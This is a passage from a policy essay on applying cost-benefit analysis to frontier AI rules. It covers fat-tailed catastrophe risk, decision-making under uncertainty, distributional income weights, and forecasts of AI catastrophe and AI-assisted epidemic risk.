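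We can learn little about AI from this evidence. The declines came mostly from wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices in single countries, and the rest of the world could still trade with those countries and send aid. Nordhaus used these cases because he doubted that climate change could hurt economies more than the Second World War did. People who worry about losing control of AI fear something much worse than that war.

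His other objections are stronger. If the value of a dollar had no limit, the world should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of arriving, but no society behaves that way.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include any policy. The expected loss from a danger matters to a decision only if the decision changes that danger. Suppose an audit rule would stop criminals from misusing commercial models but would do nothing to prevent an AI system from escaping human control. The risk of an escape would then be no reason to adopt the rule, however terrible the escape might be.

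Nordhaus uses earthquakes to illustrate a practical test. Officials who decide how far from a fault people may build could start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer and larger ones. If the best distance hardly changes, the tail doesn't matter to the decision. An agency could do the same for AI. The $1 billion rule above passes only if the agency counts events that kill up to about 11 million people, so the agency would have to defend its estimates for events that large. If the rule cost $500 million, it would pass even if the agency counted only events that kill up to a million people, and the agency wouldn't need to settle the dispute about the tail.

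Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, examines what happens if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. In his simple model, *T* degrees of warming divide consumption by 1 + *T*, which makes an extra dollar (1 + *T*)<sup>2</sup> times as valuable. The table uses his formulas to show the average value of an extra dollar under several limits, where 1 is its value without warming.

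| Value of a dollar stops rising when consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

Any limit makes the expected loss finite. If the limit is low enough, the thin-tailed distribution even justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because moderately bad outcomes are more likely under it. Pindyck concludes that the choice between fat and thin tails can't settle policy by itself, because policy depends on the cost of preventing a catastrophe, its probability and the harm it would do.

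The table also supports Weitzman. Moving the limit from 91% to 99% hardly changes the answer with the thin tail, but makes it about five times as large with the fat tail. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails than to the technical details, and Pindyck's criticism does not refute those ideas.

For AI, the obvious limit on losses is the death of everyone alive, and calculations that use the value of a statistical life already include it. The remaining question is how bad extinction is compared with other disasters. In the invented example, the chance that everyone dies accounts for 100 of the 1,460 expected deaths a year. If an analyst treated extinction as 100 times worse than 8 billion deaths, because it also prevents all future generations, that chance would count as 10,000 expected deaths a year and outweigh everything else. An agency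 can avoid this by counting only living people, as Shulman and Thornley recommend, but that is an ethical choice that better data could not settle.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Nordhaus and Pindyck still assume that analysts can put rough probabilities on the outcomes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can do this, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that such uncertainty is real and that AI may involve it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. We could press a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer.

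Uncertainty doesn't always prevent a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it whatever the probabilities. Break-even analysis works here because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. It fails if the benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion and nobody can say which part of the range is more likely.

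One old suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary. The answer can depend on how we list them. If we list "disaster" and "no disaster", disaster has a probability of one half. If we split "no disaster" into "great benefits" and "modest benefits", its probability falls to one third.

Another option is the maximin rule, which is to pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks sensible, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

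Sunstein defends maximin only in cases like this. He relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when three conditions hold together: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe choice guarantees, and the other choices could have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

The first and last of Rawls's conditions may well fit advanced AI, if its risks include human extinction. The condition about gains fits badly, because if AI could cure major diseases, patients would care a great deal about losing those cures. Sunstein warns that maximin runs into serious trouble when avoiding the worst case would impose high costs, remove a chance of "miracles" or create new dangers of unknown probability. Maximin is easier to apply to a narrow measure than to a general halt in AI development.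 For example, a ban on publishing instructions for making a pathogen would give up little of value.

### Phillips-Robins's case for using numbers anyway

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King also reject putting numbers on catastrophic risks. In a passage Phillips-Robins quotes, they argue that anyone who puts a probability on a terrible pandemic, a nuclear war or "our subjection to robots" is fooling themselves and their audience. They think we can talk about such events only by telling stories.

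Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, replies that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one. Someone may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if she takes the train to work, she shows that she thinks it is small. Officials are in the same position, because doing nothing is also a choice. If an agency rejects a $300 million rule against a $1 trillion disaster because it costs too much, it is acting as if the rule would cut the chance of the disaster by less than 3 in 10,000.

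Phillips-Robins also uses an argument about betting. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a disaster happens and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 either way. To avoid sure losses like this, people need consistent estimates, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Critics answer that nobody has to accept strange bets. He concedes this but says a government can't avoid betting on its own policies.

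His reply shows that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but not that anyone has good grounds for that limit. Kay and King could accept that the agency acted as if the probability were below 3 in 10,000 and still say that the figure isn't based on knowledge. Phillips-Robins answers that the remedy for poor estimates is better ones. This is more convincing where better evidence is within reach, as it would be for testing whether a model helps people make weapons.

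Phillips-Robins also rejects the precautionary principle, most versions of which require governments to act strongly against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. He treats maximin as one version. A regulator following maximin would reject a heart drug that would save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect that would harm millions. The regulator would reject almost any other drug for the same reason.

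A regulator could apply the principle only to threats above some minimum probability, but it would then still need probabilities. Precaution also gives no direction when there are dangers on both sides. Phillips-Robins points out that AI might cure the worst diseases or might destroy humanity, and a regulator told only to avoid the worst outcome wouldn't know which danger to avoid.

Maximin can also fail to rank policies. An agency might compare a reporting rule, an audit rule and a waiting period. None of them makes an AI catastrophe impossible, so all three have the same worst case as doing nothing. The agency would want to know which one lowers the chance of catastrophe most for its cost, but maximin ignores probabilities.

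### Numbers with written reasons

Like Broughel, Phillips-Robins worries about Pascal's mugging, so he doesn't want agencies to rely on the numbers alone. He recalls that some scientists suggested particle accelerators might create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. By that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of at least $600 million, so a speculative worry could stop a valuable experiment.

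One answer is to consider how reliable the estimate is. Most government programmes have modest effects, so an analyst can readily believe that a new one will save ten lives. A claim that it will save billions is more likely to result from an error in the calculation. On some models of how people should update their beliefs, a larger claimed benefit lowers the expected benefit, because the claim's credibility falls faster than the claimed benefit grows.

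For these reasons, Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to Circular A-4 in 2022. Agencies would estimate, as far as they could, the costs and benefits of rules that affect catastrophic risks, and would account for fat tails. When the result depended on a low probability of an enormous loss or gain, they would also have to give a plausible written case for the rule. He wanted to stop agencies from ignoring catastrophic risks and to stop anyone from demanding more certainty than the subject allows.

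Suppose an agency claims that a reporting rule is worth $1 billion because it would cut the chance of a $100 trillion AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Under the amendment, the agency would also have to describe the danger, explain what officials would do with the reports, and say why developers would not take the same steps without the rule. If it could not explain these things, readers would have good reason to ignore the $1 billion estimate. An agency could do most of this under the 2003 text, which already lets it describe effects it can't put a dollar value on.

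Written reasons can also mislead, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Phillips-Robins mentions this bias as a problem for probability estimates, but it affects written arguments at least as much. He also doesn't say which should prevail when the numbers support a rule but the written reasons for it are weak. Still, his proposal would give critics more to examine than a number or a story alone.

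Farber (2022) similarly warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that agencies could seriously distort their analysis by ignoring catastrophes whose probability they may be unable to estimate, such as runaway AI.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Even if agencies knew every probability, they could go wrong by studying each catastrophe separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two disasters that will both happen at a known date unless prevented. Each would halve consumption, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption both now and later. Without prevention, someone who consumes $80,000 a year would be left with $40,000 after one disaster and $20,000 after both.

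| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | $80,000 | $20,000 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | $52,000 | $26,000 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | $33,800 | $33,800 | −4.73 |

The score adds up satisfaction in the two periods, with η at 2, and higher is better. Taken alone, each prevention project passes a cost-benefit test, because people would pay up to 40% of consumption for it and it costs 35%. But the best choice is to prevent only one disaster. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more than the first 35% did. They would pay at most 60% of their consumption to prevent both, less than the 80% they would pay if the two amounts simply added up.

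The threat of one disaster can also make preventing another more valuable. People would pay 33% of their income to prevent a disaster if it were the only one, but 40% if a second one also threatened, because money is worth more in a poorer future. The risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war can therefore raise the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, even though preventing each of the three draws on the same income.

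Martin and Pindyck find that the benefits of several projects add together while their costs multiply, if we measure both in terms of satisfaction. They write *B* for a project's benefit and *K* for its cost. If society is already going to prevent the first disaster, preventing a second is worthwhile only if

*B*<sub>2</sub>/*K*<sub>2</sub> > 1 + *B*<sub>1</sub>.

In the example, *B* is 0.67 and *K* is 0.54 for each disaster. The ratio is 1.24, which is below the required 1.67.

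Funding projects in order of importance doesn't solve the problem. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which society does best by preventing two and skipping the third, even though preventing the third has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. Many small disasters can cause the same difficulty. If people would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each one and the cost is 1.5%, it is best to prevent about 17, however many more there are.

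Assessing a policy on its own can cause large errors when it is as expensive as Jones's proposal to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on AI safety, which would leave much less for everything else. The error is small for most individual rules. A rule that costs $10 billion a year takes about 0.03% of American GDP, so an agency can assess it alone. If the government planned to spend several per cent of GDP on each of AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, it would need to assess them together.

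### Keeping options open

The 2003 circular's reason for waiting is that better information may arrive before a decision that is hard to reverse. Economists call this option value. As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. The model has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing society $10 billion in benefits, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and causing $100 billion of harm. If the developer publishes now, the expected gain is $9.5 billion minus $5 billion, or $4.5 billion.

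Suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefits of a safe model to $9 billion. The developer would publish the model only if it was safe, for an expected gain of $8.55 billion. Waiting is worth about $4 billion more than publishing immediately, even though publishing immediately would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

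Waiting is better only if the tests reveal something useful and a mistake would be hard to undo. If the tests showed nothing useful, the developer would be in the same position a year later and would have lost money by waiting. If the developer kept the weights private and could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, the harm might be $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Releasing now would then be worth $9 billion on average, more than waiting. A waiting period therefore makes more sense for published weights than for a model that stays on the developer's computers.

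Delay can also do permanent harm. If the model would speed up the discovery of a treatment, some patients who could have been saved will die during the year of testing. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the $4 billion advantage of waiting disappears if the delay causes about 285 additional deaths on average. If AI could help prevent pandemics, a long delay also leaves the world exposed for longer, and a pandemic in that time could be as irreversible as an AI disaster.

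Climate economists face the same conflict. Pindyck notes that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to act early, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. Weitzman adds that learning helps only if it comes before the damage becomes irreversible.

Sunstein also argues that an agency should compare the costs and benefits of delay, but that if it is waiting because it lacks information, it probably lacks the information to make that comparison too. It can still design a delay to produce information. A three-month wait with specified tests, which ends early if the model passes, gives up less than a wait of unknown length with no tests, and officials are more likely to learn from it whether they should wait again.

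## The case for counting a dollar by who gains or loses it

Weitzman's theorem depends on the idea that a dollar matters more to people who have less. He applied it to a poorer future, but it also applies to rich and poor people today. A poor family might need $100 to pay its electric bill, while a rich family might not notice the same amount. Distributional weights account for this difference, and OMB let agencies use them until the reversal in early 2025.

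### How the 2023 weights worked

Economists call the falling value of extra dollars diminishing marginal utility. OMB suggested a formula that turns it into a weight for each income group:

weight = (group's median income / US median income)<sup>−1.4</sup>

The 1.4 sets how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If it were 0, every dollar would count the same, as in ordinary analysis. McKenney (2023) explains in *Updating Circular A-4* that OMB got 1.4 by averaging the results of nine studies. OMB also used 1.4 in its model of risk aversion.

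If the median income is $80,000, a household on $40,000 gets a weight of 2.64, one on $160,000 gets 0.38, and one on $800,000 gets 0.04. A dollar taken from the $40,000 household then counts as much as $66 taken from the $800,000 household.

Agencies could choose whether to use weights, but those that did had to apply them to both costs and benefits and publish the ordinary estimate alongside. They could present the weighted figure as their main estimate unless it was less informative than the ordinary one.

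The weights correct only for income. They don't address the problem Olson described, in which people with small stakes fail to lobby, because those people may be rich or poor.

### Who really pays for an AI rule

Suppose a frontier AI rule costs $100 million a year and prevents fraud against median-income households. The table shows its weighted net benefits for two guesses at how much fraud it prevents.

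| Who finally pays | Weight | Weighted cost ($ million) | Net benefits if it prevents $60 million of fraud | Net benefits if it prevents $150 million of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with ten times the median income | 0.04 | 4 | 56 | 146 |
| Consumers on the median income | 1 | 100 | −40 | 50 |
| Households on half the median, who lose cheap AI services | 2.64 | 264 | −204 | −114 |

An ordinary analysis, without weights, gives the figures in the middle row no matter who pays. With weights, the weaker rule passes if rich owners pay, and the stronger rule fails if poor households pay. People who expect weights to favor regulation are usually assuming the case in the top row.

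An agency therefore has to find out who pays in the end. A developer that faces higher costs may raise prices, cut pay or accept lower profits, and much depends on the type of cost. An annual audit fee that doesn't vary with the number of customers gives a developer little reason to raise prices, because the fee doesn't change which price earns the most. The developer's owners would probably pay most of it. A waiting period harms users directly because it delays their access to new models.

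Even when owners pay, they may not be rich on average. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, estimated who would bear the cost of a proposed federal rule on talc in cosmetics. Households that own shares had an average weight of 0.447. But nonprofit organizations hold almost 40% of US shares, and Acland assumed that their spending benefits everyone equally. A dollar spread evenly over the population gets a weight of about 2.04 because it reaches many poor people. After Acland also included pension funds, the average weight for all owners was 1.03.

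At that weight, $100 million taken from shareholders counts as $103 million, not $4 million. Acland used an exponent of 1.6, which is higher than OMB's, and his weight is for shareholders in general. The founders, employees and investment funds that own much of a private AI developer may be richer. Still, an agency couldn't assume that a cost to AI companies falls on billionaires.

Acland's other results also went against his expectations. Consumers received the benefits of the talc rule and paid its costs, but those who paid most were poorer than those who gained most. The weight was 1.40 on consumers' benefits and 1.96 on their costs, so a rule with $10 million of benefits and $9 million of costs would pass an unweighted test and fail a weighted one. He expected weights to greatly strengthen the case for a rule to protect workers from heat, but they raised the ratio of benefits to costs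 only from 1.18 to 1.29, because the workers were not especially poor and the people paying were not especially rich.

### Why OMB left the value of a life alone

OMB told agencies not to apply weights to the value of a statistical life. Agencies already use one figure for everyone, although poorer people would pay less for the same cut in risk. OMB reasoned that the amount people will pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall.

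Based on the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per statistical life, someone on half the median income would then pay at a rate of only $5.4 million. Multiplying that by the person's weight of 2.64 gives $14.2 million. Someone on twice the median would pay at a rate of $37.5 million, which a weight of 0.38 also brings to $14.2 million. Using $14.2 million for everyone therefore already includes the weights. If an agency applied them again, it would value the poorer person's life at $37.5 million and the richer person's at $5.4 million.

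For a rule whose main benefit is fewer deaths, weights can change only the cost side. To justify $100 million a year, the rule would have to prevent about seven deaths a year if median consumers paid and 19 if households on half the median paid. If the rich owners paid, preventing one death every three or four years would be enough. The weights would not change the benefit side of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which values lives saved from a catastrophe.

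Weighting dollars by income makes a rule harder to justify when poor people pay for it, which protects them from having to buy more safety than they want. Suppose a rule prevents one death a year among households on half the median income and costs those households $10 million, when they would have paid only $5.4 million. An ordinary analysis values the prevented death at $14.2 million and approves the rule. A weighted analysis raises the cost to $26.4 million and rejects the rule, as the households themselves would have done. Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, similarly find that whether a poorer group prefers the average value of life depends on how much of the cost it bears.

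Two of OMB's reviewers, Aldy and Viscusi, pointed out that using a single value of life for everyone already redistributes toward the poor. This weakens the case for weighting benefits, but not the case for weighting costs, which ordinary analysis still counts dollar for dollar.

### The argument that ordinary analysis already has weights

OMB's best argument was that every analysis uses weights. To add up dollars, an analyst has to decide how much each person's dollar counts. The ordinary method gives everyone a weight of 1, which measures well-being correctly only if a dollar makes the same difference to everyone.

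In *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Equity* (2023), Yale law professor Zachary Liscow gives an example in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency can build one of two flood barriers, each for $10 million. The first would save 50 homes worth $210,000 each, or $10.5 million. The second would save 100 homes worth $90,000 each, or $9 million. The ordinary test approves the first and rejects the second, even though the second would protect twice as many families. If the families in the cheaper homes had half the median income and the others had the median income, weighting would raise the second barrier's benefits to $23.8 million and leave the first's at $10.5 million.

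Official values of time have a similar effect. The LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that current policy values an hour saved by an airport at $63 and an hour saved on a bus line at $25. An agency that valued time saved by AI this way would treat a delay to a tool for lawyers as more costly than an equal delay to a tool for bus drivers.

Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, separate two reasons for weighting that people often conflate. "Utility-weights" correct for the fact that a poor person's willingness to pay understates how much she gains. "Equity-weights" add a preference for helping disadvantaged people. OMB's formula is of the first type. Someone with no particular objection to inequality can accept it, since it is meant only to measure well-being more accurately.

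Supporters can also appeal to existing law. Executive Order 12866 lists "distributive impacts" and "equity" as part of net benefits, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* notes. Agencies have mostly ignored both. *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* finds that only two of 187 analyses from 2003 to 2021 gave the net benefits for a particular demographic group.

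### What the reviewers objected to

Most of OMB's nine reviewers wanted agencies to say more about who gains and who loses. But by Blomquist's count, all except Romer, who didn't address the point, wanted the unweighted figure to remain the main estimate. Gillingham would have allowed a weighted estimate beside it, while Viscusi wanted OMB to delete the section on weights altogether. OMB kept the option of a weighted main estimate anyway.

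Their practical objection was that nobody can reliably say who bears a rule's costs. In his own review, *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist describes research on cleaner air in Los Angeles. Families in the poorest of 103 school districts ended up worse off because of changes such as higher rents, while those in Beverly Hills gained the most. An analyst who looked only at where the air improved would have wrongly concluded that the poorest district gained.

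Blomquist also objects on philosophical grounds that diminishing marginal utility describes one person at two incomes. It doesn't follow that a dollar gives less to a rich person than to a different, poorer person, because nobody can measure the two people's satisfaction on the same scale. The logic is correct but hard to accept in full, since someone who thought such comparisons impossible would have no reason to prefer giving $100 to a homeless person over giving it to a billionaire. The objection is a better argument against a precise exponent. Acland cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0, so a cost of $100 million to households on half the median income could count as anything from $230 million to $400 million.

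Cordes would have agencies show efficiency and distribution separately, as official analyses of tax bills do, and let elected officials weigh them. Blomquist adds that analysts who choose weights face pressure to support their agency's policies. Being able to pick whichever estimate looks better does tempt them to do so. An agency could reduce this temptation by publishing the costs and benefits for each income group, as Romer suggested, so that readers could apply their own weights.

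### How weights can go wrong at the extremes

The formula gives enormous weights to people with almost no income. A household on 1% of the median income gets a weight of about 630. Hahn and Muller call this a "dictator paradox". When they applied such weights to a proposal for cleaner air, the poorest 0.01% of households accounted for 66% of the net benefits. Some households with very low incomes are not poor, such as a retired couple living on savings.

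Acland deals with this by limiting the weights to between 0.2 and 5, and FEMA treats everyone below the 5th percentile of income as if they were at that percentile. Acland admits that his limits are arbitrary, but they matter for AI because the 0.2 floor makes the $100 million cost to rich owners count as $20 million instead of $4 million.

The economist Arnold Harberger raised a deeper problem in 1978. He pointed out that weights could justify carrying ice cream by camel from a rich oasis to a poor one even if most of it melted on the way. With OMB's exponent, if the rich oasis has four times the income of the poor one, the trip is worthwhile as long as at least about 15% of the ice cream arrives.

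An AI rule could work in the same way. Suppose an agency made developers spend $50 million on free services for households with half the median income, with no effect on safety. If the cost fell on owners with ten times the median income, it would count as $2 million. The rule would pass even if the households valued the services at only $1 million, because that would count as $2.6 million. With Acland's floor, the households would have to value them at about $3.8 million, still a very poor return on $50 million. Supporters could answer that an agency must compare alternatives and would surely find a better use for the money. But an agency often has no power to choose the better use, such as sending people cash.

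### Would taxes do the job better?

In the 1990s, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard law professors, made the most influential argument for leaving redistribution to taxes. Suppose a rule costs high earners 1% of their income and passes the money to poorer people. It discourages work just as much as a 1% tax would, since either way an extra $1,000 of earnings brings in $10 less. If the rule is also inefficient, so that only $7 of each $10 reaches anyone, society loses the other $3, which a tax would avoid. On this view, agencies should choose AI rules by ordinary net benefits, and Congress should help the poor through taxes and transfer payments.

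Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, adds that ordinary analysis also ignores the wealth that society loses through redistribution. An agency that adopted weights without estimating this loss would count the benefits of redistribution but not the lost wealth.

Liscow (2022), in *Redistribution For Realists*, accepts the theory but says it fails in practice. Many voters are reluctant to redistribute through taxes but willing to do so through areas like transportation, food and housing. If redistribution through taxes never happens, a poor household that loses from an "efficient" rule is not compensated.

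Liscow's reply is persuasive for a new bus line but less so for frontier AI, because voters may not think of model audits as a way to help the poor, and Congress could more easily share AI profits by taxing them. But his point about losers still applies, so an agency that knows a waiting period would mostly hurt poorer users shouldn't ignore this just because Congress could compensate them.

Weighting also carries a legal risk. McKenney cites the Supreme Court's 2015 statement that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Opponents could use that statement against a rule that passes a cost-benefit test only with weights, such as the weaker rule in the table above.

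### Who has gained from AI so far

Most of the early gains from generative AI seem to have gone to users. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much money they would want in exchange for going without the tools for a month. They estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, while the main developers took in roughly $7 billion. If this is roughly right, a rule that delayed new models would mainly hurt users, and the top row of the table would describe it poorly.

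But richer people usually ask for more money to give something up, which is the bias that weights should correct. To apply weights, an agency would need to know how the $97 billion is split across income groups, which a single average for all users doesn't show. Developers' profits may also grow faster than users' gains if a few companies come to dominate the market.

The evidence on wages is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found in 2025 that chatbots had changed neither earnings nor hours by more than about 1%. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found, also in 2025, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers, while pay had changed much less. Both findings can be true, since employers may hire fewer beginners without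 changing existing workers' pay or hours. All of this research covers much weaker models than today's.

Wages raise a particular difficulty for a weighted analysis. If an employer replaces a worker with AI and saves what the worker loses, ordinary analysis treats that part of the change as a transfer, which cancels out. With weights, a loss to a poor worker outweighs an equal gain to a rich owner. If a safety rule slowed the replacement of low-paid workers, a weighted analysis would therefore count that as a benefit, even if the rule's purpose was to prevent cyberattacks.

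An agency would also need the workers' household incomes, which can be much higher than their own pay suggests. Acland expected teachers in Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children, to have a weight well above 1, but he got 0.713 because many of them live with much higher earners. The young programmers and office workers in the American study might likewise live with well-paid parents or partners, or expect high salaries later.

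Who bears AI's harms is even less clear. A catastrophe would hit every income group, and its main harm would be deaths, which OMB did not weight by income. Fraud and lost jobs could fall more heavily on poorer people, but an agency would have to show this for the specific harms its rule prevents.

This evidence is too weak to support a single weight for a frontier AI rule, but it could support checking the rule against several plausible weights. If the $100 million rule prevented $300 million of fraud against median households, it would pass in every row of the table, and the agency would not need to settle which weight is right. The choice of weight affects whether the rule passes only when the benefits are between $4 million and $264 million.

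### What agencies can do now, and what Britain does

The 2003 circular tells agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups, in numbers where possible, when those effects seem important. An agency's main estimate would count every dollar the same, but the agency could still publish a table of what an AI rule would cost low-income users, small developers and shareholders. It could also choose a version of the rule that costs poorer users less, and explain why.

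HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, publishes a formula for income weights in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide for judging public policies and projects. The formula uses an exponent of 1.3, which gives weights of 2.46 at half the median income, 0.41 at twice the median and 0.05 at ten times, close to OMB's. Officials first adjust incomes for household size. They must show weighted and unweighted figures side by side, roughly as Gillingham recommended for the United States. They can describe small effects on different groups in words instead of weighting them, and full estimates of welfare effects are reserved for policies that aim to redistribute or would do so on a large scale.

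The Treasury isn't entirely consistent about the exponent, since its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 when it compares present people with richer future ones. British officials are also still working out how to trace the final effects. In May 2026 the transport ministry published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a study it had commissioned that considers how a benefit in one market can pass into others.

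British appraisals normally count only UK residents, which could matter more for a frontier AI rule than the weights. Most of the leading developers are American, so a British agency would leave out most of their owners' losses but still count the losses to British users who had to wait for a better model.

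## How likely a catastrophe is, and how much a rule would reduce the risk

Income weights change how much each dollar counts, but whether a rule against AI disasters passes a cost-benefit test depends mainly on two probabilities that an agency has to estimate. The baseline risk is the yearly chance of a disaster without the rule, and the risk reduction is how much the rule lowers that chance. Only the risk reduction counts as a benefit of the rule.

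Two officials who agree on how likely a catastrophe is could still disagree about whether to adopt a rule if they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts. Suppose they both put the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 Americans at 1% a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A rule that would stop one such attack in 20 is worth $500 million a year, and a rule that would stop one in 1,000 is worth $10 million.

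### Estimates of the baseline risk

AI Impacts, which organises the best-known survey of AI researchers, lists four rounds in its *FAQ*, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording of a question can evidently change the answer by a factor of two. Researchers who considered only the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%, which is about 0.05% a year if the risk stays constant.

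Forecasting studies define the event and the deadline more precisely. They often include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) answered questions about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

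| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' answers work out to a yearly chance of such a catastrophe, up to 2050, of about 0.04% if progress is slow and 0.2% if it is rapid. If the catastrophe struck every country equally, it would kill at least 33 million Americans, so a yearly chance of 0.2% means at least 66,000 expected American deaths a year. The same experts thought smaller disasters much more likely. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62%, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for members of the public.

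An agency couldn't simply use these figures as the baseline risk, because people who forecast a catastrophe also forecast what governments will do about it. The median expert in the same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a large one could happen. Their estimates therefore include some of the benefit of future rules, and an agency that used them would understate the risk without new rules. It would do better to ask forecasters to assume that governments adopt no new rules.

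### AI-assisted epidemics

Forecasters have studied epidemics in the most detail, estimating both the baseline risk and the effect of safeguards. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

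The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. In that same world, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and defended the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and major economies made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

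On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of yearly risk, and the precautions remove 0.85 of those points, or about nine tenths. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people worldwide, and Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, the precautions would prevent about 35 expected American deaths a year, worth $350 million. That value would rise in proportion to the death toll.

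These figures are expert opinions about a hypothetical scenario, formed without any record of similar precautions to consult. The experts also judged a package of measures that no single American agency could impose. An agency that regulated only AI developers could not count whatever part of the 0.85 points comes from screening DNA orders.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar estimate for attacks by one person or a very small group. He starts with the number of people with a relevant education, then estimates the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would fail to stop, and the share who would try in a given year. Finally, he estimates that an attack has about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people worldwide.

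In his scenario, AI helps an extra 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. He values the increase at about $100 billion a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and estimated somewhat lower figures, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

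Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths is a median, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Cost-benefit analysis uses averages, and the average of such a lopsided distribution is much higher than its median. If his uncertainty is lognormal, as is common for quantities that could be several times too high or too low, the average is nearly 60,000 deaths. An agency that used the median could understate the harm by a factor of four. Medians from panels of forecasters can mislead in the same way.

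### What a laboratory trial changed

Most participants in the 2025 study expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. They said that a model this good would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold.

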